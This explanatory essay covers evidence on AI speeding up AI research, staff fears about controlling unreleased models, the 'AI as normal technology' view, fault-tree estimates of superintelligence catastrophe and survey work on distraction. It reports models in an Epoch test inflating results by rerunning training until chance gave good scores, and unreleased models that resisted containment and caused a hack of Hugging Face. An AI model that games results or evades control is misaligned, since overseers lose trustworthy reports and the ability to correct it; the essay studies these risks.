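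METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate how fast AI capabilities were advancing, using unusual access to Anthropic's internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its conclusions. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

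Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used tests of public models instead. They found that skills relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but also becoming harder to measure.

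In October, Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon adds that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. But on 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

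The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and that help can be useful without making the whole process much faster. Things may also have changed between October and late November. Google has an interest in both statements, since a safety report is more reassuring if research has not accelerated, while claims of faster research make an interview better publicity.

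Epoch AI tested whether a model could make a useful discovery from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a way of training AI that worked as well as a recent human method neither model had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

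Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent once the researchers allowed for its slower training. That improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, although they had noted in their records that this would inflate the result. If a useless method has a 5 per cent chance of looking good in one run, it has a 64 per cent chance of looking good at least once in 20 runs. A person would have to check all of the work, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

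GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch finished its report, and their training data probably described the human method. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, while Fable 5.1 tried it but abandoned it after several bad results. Neither fully solved the task. Owen and Bye concluded that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been "exceptionally fast".

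The test is demanding because Epoch chose a human method that had worked. Many human ideas fail, so a model could fall short of it and still be as good as an ordinary researcher. The result is compatible with Anthropic's 26 per cent, because a model can lead many routine tasks without being able to invent a new method. The evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research at some companies but cannot yet do it alone. It does not show whether an explosion will follow, which depends on how quickly the gains shrink. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the public relies on the information companies choose to release.

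Faster research could also make wrong goals harder to correct. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is unsure whether anyone could solve this problem if AI improved itself without human help. Rare faults might become more common and less well understood with each generation "until we lose control of them". If 0.1 per cent of a model's decisions were harmful and the share doubled with each generation, it would reach about 51 per cent after nine generations. If each generation instead removed half of the faults it inherited, the faults would nearly disappear. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and this is one reason Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or pause development.

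People already see little of what AI agents do. According to IT之家, Anthropic's software blocked about one in 47,000 agent actions in August, out of more than a billion decisions. Other software flags roughly 100,000 conversation records a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

### The fears of staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

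The unreleased models are not yet superintelligent, since they do not far surpass people in virtually every field. But they are much more powerful than the public ones. A mathematician at Anthropic used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

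Some staff think the control problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. They also disagree about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

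These sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. "Many employees" could mean a small minority. The article also gives too little detail about the tests to tell whether the models pursued goals of their own or did their tasks in ways people had not allowed. Still, the sources know the internal debates, and neither company denied in its published reply that the models were hard to control. The article is good evidence that control is a practical problem at the leading companies, but weaker evidence that a permanent loss of control is likely.

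### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a detailed sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In one study, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

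Narayanan and Kapoor accept the bug argument's first premise, that danger depends on power more than on intelligence. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, and would prevent a catastrophe by limiting the power people give it. They propose methods such as narrow permissions, circuit breakers, monitoring and reversible actions. Similar measures would have prevented or reduced the damage at Knight Capital and PocketOS.

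Some skeptics doubt that anyone would give an important job to a machine that misunderstands instructions. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, the owner would switch it off and redesign it long before it ran a factory. This argument is persuasive for clumsy machines, but less so for a machine that behaves well until it has more power. The skeptics regard that possibility as an engineering problem, and they expect better AI to help people detect deception as well as making it easier.

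Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption does not fit the AI companies themselves. The share of research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, and no regulator or cautious customer had to approve it first. Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of research matters less because the risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, but a company that lets an unreleased model work on its own systems has already deployed it.

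"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by an AI with the wrong goal, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and later measurements all but ruled out an impact. The paper also makes testable predictions of its own, including that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

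Because experts are unlikely to agree, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because many services would then depend on the same models and could fail together.

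Most of this would be useful whoever is right. They acknowledge one exception, the open release of models, which spreads power more widely but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Resilience is also designed for a society that survives the first shock and can still act, so it would offer much less protection after a permanent loss of control.

### How rare extremes decide the ranking

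Suppose bugs and ordinary misuse are certain to cost $10 billion a year, and superintelligence has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 trillion loss. The expected loss from superintelligence is $100 billion a year, ten times as much. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the two expected losses are equal.

A century without the catastrophe would hardly help us tell which of these figures was right. The probability of such a century is 90 per cent if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and 99 per cent if it is 1 in 10,000. Ordinary accidents, however, would have cost $1 trillion by then.

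Doubt about whether the danger exists lowers its probability, but not to zero. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the risk is zero, but would otherwise put it at 1 in 1,000, should use an overall chance of 1 in 10,000. At that chance, the two dangers are equal.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such numbers in policy. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can calculate the odds, but nobody has comparable data or an exact model for AI catastrophes. The 90 per cent in the example is a guess as well. Their objection is a good reason to distrust a precise ranking, but not to treat the probability as zero, which would also be a guess.

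Risk analysts usually estimate the chance of an event that has never happened by breaking it into parts. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, did this with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use for nuclear power stations. At the top is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has improved itself. Six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

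- AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build an AI that is able to start the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because many of the parameters were too uncertain. The result is very sensitive to these probabilities, as it is with Winfield's five conditions. If each condition has a 32 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance of all six is about 1 in 930. If each has a 22 per cent chance, it is about 1 in 8,800. Taken as yearly chances, these are close to the two figures that separate superintelligence being clearly the greater danger from the two dangers being about equal. Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the six conditions to within ten percentage points.

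The structure of the tree is uncertain too. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI's goals, but do not know whether one is enough or all four are necessary. If each measure independently has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the whole effort fails about 6 per cent of the time if one working measure is enough, and about 94 per cent of the time if all four must work.

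In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability of each condition in a similar chain of six. Multiplied together, his estimates gave about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, or roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. He later raised the total to more than 10 per cent. These figures are careful personal judgements, but no record of past cases supports them.

The fault tree also shows that the dangers of weak AI and superintelligence overlap, since a bug or a fairly narrow system could be one step towards the larger catastrophe. A coding error or interference by an adversary could make a superintelligence's goals unsafe. The path to superintelligence could even start with an AI that is worse than people at most things but especially good at programming and AI research.

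### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Bundy's complaint that superintelligence distracts from present dangers is easier to test than the danger of superintelligence itself. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments in PNAS, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

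Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Bundy's complaint, since the experiments were large and the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

But reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage, and the surveys measured opinions rather than decisions. It is easier for a person to worry about two dangers at once than for a government with a limited budget to address both. The experiments did not test how legislators use their time or how foundations divide their grants. They also could not test the conflict that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which a remedy for one danger, such as restricting open models, makes another worse.
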